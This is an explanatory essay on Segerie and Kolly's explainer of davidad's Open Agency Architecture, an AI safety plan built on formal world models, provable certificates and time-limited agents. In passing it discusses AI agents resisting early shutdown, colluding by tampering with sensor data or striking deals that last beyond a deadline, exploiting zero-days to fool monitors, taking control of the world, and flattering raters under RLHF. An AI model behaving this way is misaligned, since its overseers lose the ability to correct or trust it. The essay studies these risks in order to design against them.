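# Segerie and Kolly's explanation of davidad's Open Agency Architecture

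## What the explainer is and the ideas it relies on

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people supervising them. Much of this research tries to correct existing models or understand their internal workings. David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", proposed a different approach in December 2022, called the Open Agency Architecture (OAA). People, with a lot of help from AI, would write a mathematical description of how the world behaves and a list of things that must not happen. An AI would then search for a plan, which would go into effect only after a computer had proved that, in the world as described, the plan would very probably avoid everything on the list.

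The explainer, *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, appeared on the forum LessWrong on 19 April 2023. Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who contributed equally, wrote it because the plan takes a lot of background knowledge to follow and they thought it had too few public explanations. They based their account on conversations with davidad, who also proofread it and wrote much of the annex on governance, the roadmap and first research projects. They credit EffiSciences, a French group that brings people into AI safety research, with helping to make the post possible.

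Because davidad was so close to the text, the explainer is a good guide to what he meant in early 2023, but a weaker guide to whether he was right. Segerie and Kolly do keep some distance. Their conclusion opens with "This plan is crazy" and goes on to argue that the problem is crazily hard too.

### The draft and its debt to Drexler

The document they set out to explain is davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). It is very short. LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture* page lists it as a four-minute read, against twenty-one minutes for the explainer. In that space davidad separates the work into modelling the world and eliciting what people want, planning against the result, and acting in real time. He then states four hypotheses that all have to hold, and runs through ten components, most of them in a sentence or two. Further answers sit in the comments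 underneath. He called it an early draft and promised only that it was "probably worth the reader's time". (In March 2024 he added a note that his programme thesis for ARIA, a British research funding agency, had largely overtaken it.)

It is also dense. Readers need to know what a monad is to understand the footnote that describes convex subsets of probability distributions as "the canonical monad" for combining two kinds of uncertainty. One of the explainer's authors later recalled skimming the draft for fifteen minutes, not really understanding it, and deciding that it could never work. He changed his mind after thinking about it longer.

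The name and many of the broad ideas come from Eric Drexler, then at Oxford. His write-up, *The Open Agency Model* (2023), came two months after davidad's draft, but davidad was already citing Drexler's arguments in the comments to the draft. Drexler objects that discussions of dangerous AI nearly always picture a single agent, which has its own goals, makes plans that people may be unable to read, and carries them out itself, while people deal with it from outside. He proposes organising the same capabilities more like an institution. People give a goal as a prompt to several generative models, which produce competing plans; separate critics compare the plans; task-specific agents carry out the chosen one in small steps, with budgets and deadlines; and other systems monitor the results. He intends this for jobs such as building a factory, and accepts a single agent for driving a car or playing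 a board game.

Drexler says that an arbitrarily capable model could fill any of the roles. Safety in his proposal comes from keeping the roles separate and from chances to intervene, so that imperfect alignment does less damage.

davidad keeps the separation of roles and asks for much more. Where Drexler has critics who judge a plan, davidad wants a proof. And the thing that finally acts in the world is less of an "agency" than the name suggests: Kolly and Segerie describe its top-level decision-maker as something that can function almost like an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work). The institution is mostly around it, in the people and programs that build the model, set the limits and approve the result.

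### What the plan is for, and why davidad wanted a new one

davidad wants an AI that uses ethical means to help humanity get out of the acute risk period, without itself creating catastrophic risks worse than those people already face. This aim is narrower than "solving alignment". The acute risk period lasts as long as somebody's AI could do irreparable harm and nothing reliably prevents it. His earlier post *AI Neorealism* lists the ways he thinks this harm could happen. People could use an AI to seize or destroy the world, or an AI could do so on its own. AI systems could also buy up nearly all means of production through transactions that each look innocent, persuade people to adopt arbitrary goals, or push armed forces into striking first.

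In the same post, davidad says he does not need an AI that shares human values, "including all that is good and beautiful", or one that optimises the world for whatever its operators typed in. He thinks neither is likely to be on the critical path, given how little time he expects there to be. Under the draft, he adds that he would prefer AIs one could trust as virtuous moral agents, but fears that nobody will manage to build them before AGI arrives. OAA is therefore a stopgap, and he accepts that something more ambitious has to follow it.

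Kolly and Segerie give two premises for starting afresh. The first is that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and its variations will not be enough to align language models. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Even OpenAI, which had made RLHF its main technique, wrote in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) that it did not expect RLHF to be enough for AGI. RLHF is limited because people can rate only what they can evaluate, and because a model may learn to tell its raters what they want to hear.

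The second premise matters more. Interpretability researchers try to work out from a neural network's internals what it is computing, and Kolly and Segerie assume that nobody will be able to do this for an arbitrary model. They expect it to be easier to build an understandable model of the world piece by piece. davidad argues in the comments to his draft that a useful network will always contain more than anyone understands, whereas people building a model of the world can discard whatever they don't understand and keep the rest. He doubts that this works for the part that makes decisions, since the best play even in a game with simple rules, such as Go, can be far beyond what people understand. For that part he relies on proofs, which cover the whole network whether or not anyone understands it.

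The first half of this premise has held up fairly well. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" during 2025. Anthropic's team had long aimed at a full account of the mechanisms inside its models, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift to work that can help safety within about 6 to 18 months. Neither team has shown that full reverse-engineering is impossible, and both still find partial insight useful, but these teams were the best placed to prove the premise wrong. None of this supports the second half, the claim that an understandable world model is easier to build.

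### The contrast with OpenAI's plan

Kolly and Segerie contrast the Open Agency Architecture with OpenAI's strategy, which was to have AI find better alignment methods if existing ones are inadequate. They almost certainly mean the strategy in OpenAI's August 2022 document. They refer readers to criticisms by Akash, a LessWrong writer, whose *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* dates from December 2022. OpenAI restated the idea in *Introducing Superalignment* in July 2023, after the explainer was published. It aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and gave itself four years to solve the problem.

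In 2022, OpenAI argued for training models on human feedback, then training models that help people evaluate work too hard for them to judge alone, and using both to train models that do alignment research. OpenAI believed that judging such research is much easier than producing it, so human researchers could shift to reviewing it. The AI would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, which should make it easier to align than a general system. OpenAI also acknowledged that the least capable model that could help might already be too dangerous if it is misaligned.

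Segerie and Kolly call automating alignment research a meta-level plan, meaning a plan for getting a plan. davidad's plan is object-level because it says what to build, which they count in its favour. They also prefer what would happen if it failed. davidad expects that if one of his hypotheses is false, people will find out before deployment and the project will be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". Segerie and Kolly fear that a failed attempt to automate alignment research could end in a race.

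Segerie and Kolly note that davidad's plan also needs very powerful language models, to write the world model. They put the required level above that of an AI able to publish at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and they take the NeurIPS level as the threshold for recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI. So by the time anyone could carry out davidad's plan, this dangerous feedback loop would already be possible, and only firm global coordination would keep laboratories from starting it. They thought AI that could help with alignment research was much closer, and they conclude that OpenAI's plan "may still be more realistic". They also suggest that OpenAI's automated researchers might come up with davidad's plan themselves.

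Segerie and Kolly judged well what would come first. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But public benchmarks already measure these faults, and the paper distinguishes them from problems where flawed human judgement might let an AI's errors through. The original hope was to hand over nearly all of the thinking, so the hard part remains to be done. The feedback loop that worried Kolly and Segerie is also at least partly under way. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI says its agents now do three days of work for every day its human researchers do.

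### Reading the explainer, and the terms it needs

Kolly and Segerie make the draft readable mainly by telling people what to skip. Their reading guide allows five minutes for an overview, five for the main diagram (ignoring the notation), ten for the important components and ten for the discussion that follows. They star seven of the sixteen components as important and call the rest "not essential", including the bargaining solver, which picks a policy that the various stakeholders can accept. This is a little odd, because political bargaining is later one of their five main criticisms. They follow the criticisms with five hopes and end the annex with projects small enough for an internship.

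A handful of terms recur throughout, and one set of traffic lights at a crossroads is enough to illustrate them.

A *formal world model* describes how the world behaves in a mathematical language precise enough for proofs. For the crossroads, it would cover how cars arrive, how fast they go and how long they take to stop. It consists of a transition model, which gives the possible next states of the crossroads, and an observation function, which gives the partial view of each state that the sensors in the road pick up. Kolly and Segerie suggest imagining the model davidad wants as a cross between Google Earth and a very realistic video game.

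A *desideratum* is a formally stated condition on what may or should happen, such as "the two roads never have a green light at the same time". Mathematically, it is a function that classifies sequences of states and actions as desirable or undesirable. davidad gives the example that someone who knows nothing about music can still be confident that their hearing is safe, as long as the volume stays below 80 decibels. He is betting that safety from catastrophe has similar limits, which are far easier to write down than everything people value.

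A *policy* is a rule that tells an AI system which action to take, given what it has seen and done so far. For a traffic light, one such rule might be to switch if five cars are waiting on the side road and the main road has had forty seconds of green. In OAA the policy would be a neural network, and nobody could read such a rule directly from it.

*Reinforcement learning* finds a policy by trial and error, using a score. A program runs the simulated junction many thousands of times, earns a point for each car that gets through, and adjusts its policy towards whatever raised its total. The policy with the best score may well be one that never gives the side road a green light, even when a car has been waiting there for hours.

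*Model checking* guards against surprises of this sort. A model checker is a program that covers every combination of lights, queues and timers the model allows, whereas engineers who test the lights might only watch them for a month and see no accident. The program either proves that the two roads never have green together or fails to. If the model includes chance, it instead proves a bound on the probability that they do. The proof covers the junction as modelled, so it does not apply to the real junction if the model has the wrong stopping distance.

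The last idea is *uncertainty to which no probability can be given*, or Knightian uncertainty. Suppose a stadium opens next to the crossroads, and nobody knows how many drivers will run the red light on match days. The engineers agree only that it will be somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 500. A *credal set* keeps every probability distribution that fits what they know, instead of making them pick one, and scores each policy by its worst case:

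value of a policy = the minimum, over all distributions *p* in the set, of the expected score under *p*

So the pause when both roads have a red light must be long enough for one driver in 500. A wider range of probabilities means a longer pause, so fewer cars get through the junction. Credal sets are the part that davidad's plan needs from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of uncertainty developed largely by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy. Kolly and Segerie admit that using credal sets does nothing about unknown unknowns. If the engineers never considered a power cut, no range of probabilities in their model will allow for one.

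## How the plan is meant to work, step by step

Kolly and Segerie break the plan into four steps: understand the problem, devise a plan, examine the solution and carry out the plan. The AI's plan affects the real world only in the fourth step. As an invented example, suppose an AI system will set the gates of a dam above a town every hour. Farmers want water, the townspeople want to avoid floods, and both groups have agreed that the probability of a flood must not exceed 1% a week.

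### Step 1: people and AI write down the world and the limits

The plan's inputs are existing science and what people want. An agenda-setting system, a kind of recommender, suggests what to model and which wish to formalise next. It also helps stakeholders choose the "pivotal process", the large intervention that is supposed to end the acute risk period. Kolly and Segerie give nanobots everywhere and a very persuasive chatbot as examples.

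*Modellers*, which are language models close to AGI, then turn scientific knowledge into formal models, and people verify the result line by line. davidad hopes to reduce people's part of this work to something like code review and comments in plain language. Where scientists disagree, the world model includes all the rival theories, so it is a collection of models. Some modellers look for events that the model allows but a human would find very surprising, such as the lake rising two metres overnight without rain, which would show that the model is missing something.

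*Elicitors* similarly help people express their desiderata in the formal language of the world model. Some also search for outcomes that satisfy every desideratum but that people would still hate. For example, an empty lake would satisfy the requirement that the lake never flood the town. Most desiderata are prohibitions, such as not raising anyone's probability of dying, and a few describe what the AI should achieve. davidad wants to write many of the prohibitions in terms of Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a boundary around something, such as a person, through which all influence between inside and outside has to pass.

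In reply to a question under Kolly and Segerie's post, davidad said that several humans should understand, discuss and sign off on the desiderata. He was happy for AI assistants to help write them, but he insisted on automated red-teamers, which are programs that try to find flaws in the result.

The plan uses two version-control systems, like the ones programmers use to track changes to code, one for the world model and one for preferences. The world model's system logs who approved each piece, where reviewers defer to one another and where they agree to disagree. Preferences need their own system because a change to the model can break a desideratum. If hydrologists split "the river" into a main channel and a flood plain, someone has to rewrite the rule that the river must stay below four metres.

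The result is a world model and a list of desiderata, both approved by humans. Kolly thinks the models probably shouldn't be public, and he admits that keeping them private makes it harder to invite many researchers from many countries to help.

### Why davidad wants category theory

A hydrologist might describe the river with differential equations, while an engineer might describe the gates with a Markov chain, a model that moves between states such as "working" and "stuck" with given probabilities. A flood can start when a gate sticks during heavy rain, so the proof has to cover both models together. The models may also differ in scale. Kolly and Segerie give the example of a robot in a room where a chemistry experiment is under way. The model has to include chemistry to rule out an explosion, but without the experiment it would not have to simulate molecules.

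davidad doesn't want to solve this by fixing a list of the kinds of things that exist. As Dalrymple argued in *Safeguarded AI* (2024), his programme thesis for ARIA, people should build a meta-ontology instead, a common mathematical language in which experts can write different models and connect them. Differential equations are already one such language, but they don't cover everything.

Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how things compose. A category has objects, arrows between them, and a rule for joining two arrows when one ends where the other begins. One arrow might be the process that turns rain into river flow, and another the process that turns river flow into a lake level. The rule then gives the combined process from rain to lake level, even if different people built the parts. Similar tools can connect a detailed model with a coarse one. Modellers have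 to show that running the detailed model for a day and then simplifying the result gives the same answer as simplifying first and then running the coarse model for a day.

Uncertainty has to compose too. Today's lake level leads to a credal set over tomorrow's levels, and each of those levels leads to another credal set for the day after. A *monad* supplies the rule for flattening these nested sets into one, and the "canonical monad" in davidad's footnote does this for credal sets.

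Nora Ammann now directs the ARIA programme. In the 2026 version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she notes that electronic circuits, graphs and several other modelling notations are all diagrams in the sense of category theory, so one framework can represent them all. The programme is still trying to work out the meta-ontology, and even a perfect one would only ensure that the pieces fit together.

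### The pieces in symbols

Let S be the set of possible states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. C(S) is the set of credal sets over S, and Δ(A) is the set of ordinary probability distributions over A. An asterisk means "any finite sequence of".

| Piece | Type | For the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Observation function | S → O | What the gauges show, given the real state of lake, river and soil |
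| Transition model | S × A → C(S) | The range of probabilities for the next hour's state, given the gate setting |
| Desideratum | (S × A)* → {met, violated} | Whether a week's events include a flood |
| Policy | (A × O)* → Δ(A) | The probability of each gate setting, given all earlier readings and settings |
| Certificate | A proof that P(desiderata met) ≥ *p* for every distribution the model allows | The probability of a week without a flood is at least 99% |

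The policy takes the whole history as input because the latest gauge reading may not show how wet the soil is. It outputs an ordinary probability distribution rather than a credal set, because there is no uncertainty about the probabilities the policy itself uses. The desiderata are a little simpler here than in the draft, where davidad gives each trajectory a grade of at most 0. A separate function scores how much each desideratum matters. Kolly and Segerie call his setup of this function "a little weird", and he agreed that a list of pairs would be more natural.

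A desideratum can also compare the AI's actions with doing nothing. In one example, Dalrymple requires that the AI have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would otherwise have been unharmed. Without the comparison, floods that no gate setting could prevent would count against the reservoir controller.

Dalrymple describes a certificate as an answer with enough extra information for a very simple program to check it. People must be able to verify that program by hand. A certificate is roughly like a marked route through a maze, which may be hard to find but which anyone can follow. A powerful and untrustworthy AI can therefore search for the certificate, because people only have to trust the small checker.

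### Step 2: training, proof and bargaining

This step takes the world model and the desiderata as inputs. Language models generate initial strategies, and reinforcement learning refines them inside the world model. Segerie and Kolly give MuZero as an example of a suitable learner. MuZero is DeepMind's program that learned Go and other games by planning with a model of the game.

davidad's draft and Kolly and Segerie's explainer differ slightly on the next step. In the draft, a verified simulator runs throughout training, repeatedly searching for ways the current policy could fail and feeding them back to the learner. In the explainer, model checking starts once the policy performs well enough. davidad's arrangement seems better because a policy already trained against its worst cases is more likely to pass model checking.

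davidad suggests using *branch and bound* to find a proof. The program divides all possible situations into groups and calculates an upper limit on the flood risk in each. If the limit is below 1%, it is done with that group. If not, it splits the group and tries again. AI systems can advise on where to split, which may save an enormous amount of computation. Bad or even malicious advice slows the search but can't produce a false proof. davidad also thinks this leaves the AI systems very little opportunity to coordinate against people.

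Suppose training has produced two policies for the reservoir. Policy B keeps the lake lower and delivers 30% less water than policy A. The engineers have one model with normal rain and one with storms, and these are the invented probabilities of a flood in a given week:

| | Normal rain | Storms | Average, weighted 0.9 and 0.1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.5% | 4% | 0.85% | 4% |
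| Policy B | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.63% | 0.9% |

If the engineers give the storm model a 10% chance of being right, policy A's risk is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.85%. That is within the limit, so they would choose A because it delivers more water. But with weight *w* on the storm model, A's risk is 0.5% + *w* × 3.5%, which goes over the limit once *w* exceeds one in seven, or about 14%. Few people could defend 10% against 15% for next decade's weather. A credal set avoids this choice by including every mixture of the two models. A fails because its risk is 4% when the storm model has all the weight, and B passes.

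The engineers only need to check the two models, even though there are infinitely many mixtures of them. The risk of a mixture is a weighted average of the risks under the two models, so it always lies between them. B's risk is 0.6% + *w* × 0.3%, which is at most 0.9% when *w* is between 0 and 1. With any number of models, the worst case is always at one of the extreme points, the corners of the set.

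In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) use this fact to build what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent. It stores only the corners, and in their test its worst-case regret (how far it falls short of the best possible policy) was lower than that of classical agents. But they tried it only on problems without changing states, where an agent makes the same kind of choice again and again. In a world model, the unfavourable model can differ at every step. The number of combinations therefore grows very fast, so the plan needs a clever search and can't try every corner.

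In a comment on davidad's draft, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summed up what he took to be the key hope. The set of models should be wide enough that any harmful trick in a policy shows up in at least one model, making the proof fail, but narrow enough for some useful policy to pass. In the reservoir example, A would get its certificate if the storm model were left out. If the engineers added a model with a once-in-10,000-years deluge, perhaps only keeping the lake empty would pass.

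The model of the dam leaves out earthquakes, just as the model of the crossroads leaves out power cuts. If an earthquake has cracked the dam, B's certificate therefore puts no limit on the real risk. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which defines a family of such approaches, includes this limitation in its definition, where the certificate shows that the AI meets the specification "relative to the world model". The next section discusses whether a model can be good enough for this.

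Several policies may pass, and the stakeholders will disagree about which is best. The *bargaining solver* estimates how much each stakeholder would gain from each policy. It then picks one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose the farmers and the town would gain 6 and 2 from one certified policy, 4 and 4 from a second, and 3 and 3 from a third. The solver rejects the third because both sides prefer the second. To choose between the remaining two, it needs a bargaining rule. John Nash's rule multiplies the gains and picks the highest product, which here is the second policy (4 × 4 = 16) rather than the first (6 × 2 = 12).

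davidad doesn't say which rule he would use. He does allow for a random draw, with numbers from a public source that anyone can verify, so that nobody can rig it. The desiderata will often conflict too, and Kolly and Segerie expect people to need a bargain there as well. In the example, the farmers might push for a limit of 2%. Ammann still lists fair ways of combining people's preferences among the programme's open challenges.

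### Step 3: people examine the result

People now have a neural network, a certificate and the solver's choice. Kolly and Segerie describe this step as a technical inspection, in which researchers apply interpretability and red-teaming to the policy. They add that interpretability may not be needed to prevent a catastrophe if the model checking works, but davidad expects at least one stakeholder to ask for some.

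Segerie and Kolly leave out a step from davidad's draft. In it, the stakeholders get reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, then decide, perhaps by a weighted majority vote, whether to deploy it. They can therefore reject a policy that has passed every proof. This matters because proofs can't reveal that the desiderata were incomplete. For example, Policy B cuts the water supply by 30%, and the vote might be the first time anyone asks what happens to the hospital. The stakeholders could then go back to step 1 and add a condition.

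### Step 4: a high-level policy directs short-lived agents

The approved policy works at a high level of abstraction and leaves the detailed work to narrow agents. It writes a reward function for each task, such as coding a program, moving a robot arm or talking to a patient, and the agent trains in a higher-resolution simulation of the relevant small part of the world. The top-level policy may not need its own sensors, since its main input is whether the agents have succeeded or failed. Separate modules turn the raw data from the agents' cameras and other sensors into an estimate of the state of the world, which the agents then receive. davidad wants a large ensemble of these estimators, partly to make it harder for AI systems to collude by tampering with the data.

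Neither davidad nor Kolly and Segerie describe a separate certificate for each narrow agent. So the proof about the top-level policy has to assume something about how the agents it trains will behave, which looks like a weak point. Kolly and Segerie list several limits that could help. For example, an agent might be confined to one place or one level of abstraction, or several policies might have to agree before anything happens, as with the triple computers in aircraft.

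The most important limit is on time. An agent's reward turns negative if it is still running after a deadline. Let G be the most an agent could gain by doing its task well instead of badly, and let the penalty for still running be 1,000 × G. An agent with a probability *q* of missing the deadline expects to lose *q* × 1,000 × G. If *q* is above 1 in 1,000, this loss is more than G, so the agent would do better to shut down for certain, even if that meant doing its task as badly as possible. The best policy therefore stops on time with a probability of at least 99.9%. The argument assumes that the agent can shut down for certain and that training finds something close to the best policy.

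davidad calls this a shutdown timer and is clear that it is not a shutdown button. People can press a button whenever they like, so an agent may have a reason to stop them from pressing it, or to trick them into it. A deadline comes whatever the agent does, and there is nobody to influence. But until then the timer gives people no control. The agent may still resist if someone tries to switch it off early, because that would cost it reward. It could also get help with its task now by promising another AI system something that lasts beyond the deadline.

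The two texts differ most on how long the top-level policy should run. Kolly and Segerie suggest about a week, and about a minute for the narrow agents. In the draft, davidad says the founding coalition might choose "some number of decades". A longer period means more harm if the policy locks in something bad, but it also gives researchers more time to find a more ambitious form of alignment. Davidad has also put the limit at days, with human operators deciding each time whether to redeploy, so Kolly and Segerie's figure of a week isn't a misreading.

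If the system runs for a week at a time, the certificate only has to cover that week, and people get frequent chances to correct mistakes. Kolly relies on this when he explains why the model of economics and politics can be fairly coarse, because stakeholders who dislike the effects can train another policy or change the desiderata or the model. But small risks add up when people keep restarting the system. If the reservoir has a 1% risk of flooding each week and the weeks are independent, the probability of at least one flood in a year is 1 − 0.99^52, or about 41%. To keep the total risk below 1% over ten years, the weekly limit would have to be around 0.002%. A policy that earns nothing for what happens after the week ends is also unlikely to start a project that takes years, unless the desiderata reward partial progress.

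A policy that runs for decades could finish such a project. But a policy with enough time and means to end the acute risk period could also take control of the world, so the timer offers little protection. Safety then depends almost entirely on the certificate and on a world model that has to remain accurate for decades. The desiderata would also have to remain adequate for that long. Kolly and Segerie say davidad is optimistic about finding desiderata that keep people safe for a few weeks, but they warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky.

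## Testing the plan's assumptions against readers' objections

By early 2026 the explainer had 167 points from reader votes on LessWrong, 40 comments and two retrospective reviews. davidad's own draft had 80 points. One early commenter, who had spent more than 20 hours with davidad over two months, pledged time and resources because they saw a 10–20% chance that the plan could become a credible alternative to scaled-up language models within a couple of years. Another guessed that the simulation would take about 60 years to build rather than six. Segerie wrote one of the reviews himself. The other reviewer had also talked the plan through with davidad and heard more specific tricks than the explainer contains, but remained sceptical.

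Segerie and Kolly quote Nate Soares, who doubts that davidad's technical hopes will work out but credits him with "the rare position of having technical hopes" and a plan that might be feasible if they do.

Readers argued mostly about three of davidad's four hypotheses. The fourth is that training can produce agents that respect a deadline, as the shutdown timer requires, and davidad is "pretty confident" of it.

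### Can the world model be good enough?

In the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, davidad supposes that people and AI can build a world model accurate enough, in the respects that matter, to end the acute risk period, and that a group of people can fully understand it, the way people understand existing science. Kolly and Segerie add that the model must take little enough compute to run that the policy can be trained inside it. They think the model can leave out everything below quantum chemistry, the level at which electrons determine how atoms bond. An AI that passes the checks would be too cautious to try risky physics experiments anyway.

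A commenter with years of experience simulating quantum chemistry replied that this "only" understated the difficulty. Simulations can't reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor. Calculating how quantum effects move the atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre wide can occupy hundreds of processor cores for days. People want a superintelligent AI because it may find designs they would miss. If it designed a nanomachine that depended on a weak force which the usual approximations get wrong, the world model would have to represent that force accurately before anyone could check the design.

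Another commenter suggested leaving the chemistry to a specialised system, as biologists do with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That might make the model more accurate, but AlphaFold is a neural network that nobody can interpret, so a similar system would count against the second half of davidad's hypothesis.

A better reply, from a third commenter, is that the world model is closer to "a very coarse projection of the world" than to a full simulation. Credal sets make this coarseness tolerable. If chemists can't tell whether a material superconducts, the model includes both possibilities, and a plan passes only if it is safe either way. The chemist's examples therefore make a certificate unobtainable, rather than false, for any plan that depends on the unknown chemistry. Such plans may well include those using nanobots, one of Kolly and Segerie's two examples of a pivotal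 process.

So a lot depends on whether some plan can end the acute risk period using well-understood science. davidad expects that one can. He thinks the modelling step would mostly consolidate what scientists already know, and that people need faster-than-human ingenuity for engineering. He also expects few cases where an AI could deduce from existing data that the real physics differs from people's best theory. He once criticised Stuart Russell's similar idea of provably beneficial AI because the map is not the territory. He now thinks good enough maps are plausible, though probably only with credal sets.

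Human affairs may be harder to model than chemistry. One commenter doubted that anyone could model societies, ecosystems or markets far ahead with reasonable accuracy, particularly since the system would be changing the civilisation it was modelling. Running the policy for only a week at a time reduces this problem, but it rules out plans that need a long forecast.

According to Kolly and Segerie, davidad agrees that the plan would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects but believes it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. They imagine AI going through two million scientific papers, only a handful of which would contain crucial information. They don't break down the cost, and the sceptical reviewer found the comparison with the collider very implausible.

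Writing formal text now takes much less human work than it did then. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. But Claude was formalising mathematics that people had already worked out and checked. A model of a river also has to match the actual river, and a proof checker cannot test whether it does.

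People would have to judge the match line by line in an unfamiliar formalism. Vanessa Kosoy has claimed that only three people in the world fully understand her main series of posts on infra-Bayesianism. Kolly and Segerie hope that software can hide most of the mathematics from experts in other fields, and they point to AlgebraicJulia, which tries to do this for category theory. Even so, if the project runs over budget, the reviewing is more likely to be the cause than the writing.

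### Can a short list of conditions prevent catastrophe?

"Deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions. In the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, davidad supposes that there is a set of conditions that people can understand, that available technology can satisfy, and that together imply a high probability of "existential safety".

His 80-decibel limit works because loudness is a single quantity that anyone can measure, and doctors already know what it does to ears. davidad hopes boundaries can play the same role for catastrophes. Violence and pandemics reach a person from outside, so a rule against crossing people's boundaries can cover both. Cancer develops inside the boundary, so an AI that has to respect boundaries probably couldn't make sure nobody dies of it. davidad accepts this because he is trying to secure survival, not health.

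Boundaries fit two of the dangers on davidad's list less well. An AI that buys up nearly all means of production through innocent-looking deals may not violate anyone's boundary in any one of them. An AI that talks people into arbitrary goals uses the same channel as ordinary conversation, and one commenter couldn't see how to begin proving that a given sentence won't persuade people in ways they would have rejected beforehand. This is awkward for the plan because Kolly and Segerie's other example of a pivotal process is a very persuasive chatbot.

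More conditions might help, and davidad would add a minimum of good things, such as access for everyone to the resources needed for at least their previous standard of living. But each addition makes the list longer and harder to check, and davidad himself points out that people are bad at evaluating formal statements of even a few hundred lines. He answers that the best formal versions could be surprisingly compact, and that at least three people have reviewed every one of the several billion lines in Google's codebase.

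He also defends the use of formal rules. He argues that informal human judgement is inconsistent, both between people and within the same person, and he credits increasingly formal laws with much of the historical reduction in harm. This is a fair point, but courts interpret laws, and legislatures amend them after somebody finds a loophole. A model checker applies the text exactly as written, and the stakeholders can amend it only if they survive the harm a loophole allows.

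AI assistants could help draft the conditions, though davidad warns that reading a language model's output is no substitute for understanding the formal text. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a later survey of 38 studies on formal verification for AI agents, supports his warning. It finds that AI translations from ordinary language into formal language are mostly well-formed but often wrong in meaning. A valid proof can therefore give false assurance if it rests on a mistranslated condition.

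### Can anyone prove that a policy is safe?

Soares once told Drexler that splitting a powerful AI into services would fail because either the pieces would be too weak to matter, or one of them would have enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem again. davidad accepts that the second step of his plan contains such a piece, and relies on proof to deal with it. A proof covers everything the policy does, so it rules out behaviour that violates the desiderata, whether the cause is deception, a misunderstood goal or something nobody has identified yet.

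The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis is that such proofs can become practical soon enough for a sufficient coalition of developers to want to switch. Kolly and Segerie cite fast progress on neural networks, from about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022. Neuron counts somewhat overstate the progress, though, because proofs of this kind typically show that small changes to one input, such as a photograph, can't change the network's answer. The reservoir policy makes 168 hourly decisions in a week, and each one changes the lake the next one faces. Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that model checking for agents trained by reinforcement learning worked only in simple environments, and they weren't sure it could scale up within a few years.

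One commenter noted that researchers in this field increasingly use over-approximation. Their programs compute a set that is certain to contain every state that can occur, rather than the exact set. This takes less computation and never certifies anything false, but it can fail to prove things that are true. If the computed range of lake levels grew by 5% at every hourly step, it would be about 3,600 times as wide after a week, and the proof would fail however good the policy was. Branch and bound can narrow the range, but only by splitting the problem into more cases.

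The objection that drew the longest technical exchange was about guaranteeing that a screen reliably shows which program is running on a computer. An AI could tamper with the screen by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw that the computer's defenders don't know about. The question was whether the world model would have to contain every such flaw, or whether someone would first have to verify all of the software and hardware, and how that would affect davidad's budget.

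A defender of the idea replied in the thread that nobody needs to find the flaws. During training, the system rejects and penalises any action unless the world model can rule out, with high confidence, that it exploits one. The AI should then learn to prefer simple actions that are easy to verify. The objector agreed that proving something about one action is easier than proving that a whole computer has no flaws, but still doubted that a useful AI could work under such a rule. The defender said that how much one could ask of such an AI was "wide open".

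Some evidence supports the objector. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* highlights a study of AI agents that use software tools to carry out transactions, in which blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agents to complete the task safely. Two later benchmarks show a similar pattern. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an agent trained under the rule from the start may do better than one whose actions are merely filtered.

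### AI-written proofs in 2026

The budget question has a much better answer now than in 2023. Formal verification used to take experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a firm that specialises in formal verification, announced that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

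The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of varied inputs. Each test covers only as many inputs as there is time to run. Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs that the program will exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on *any* input under 64 megabytes. The proofs are 180 million lines long (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), but nobody has to read them, because a small program checks every step.

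In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's AI agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library.

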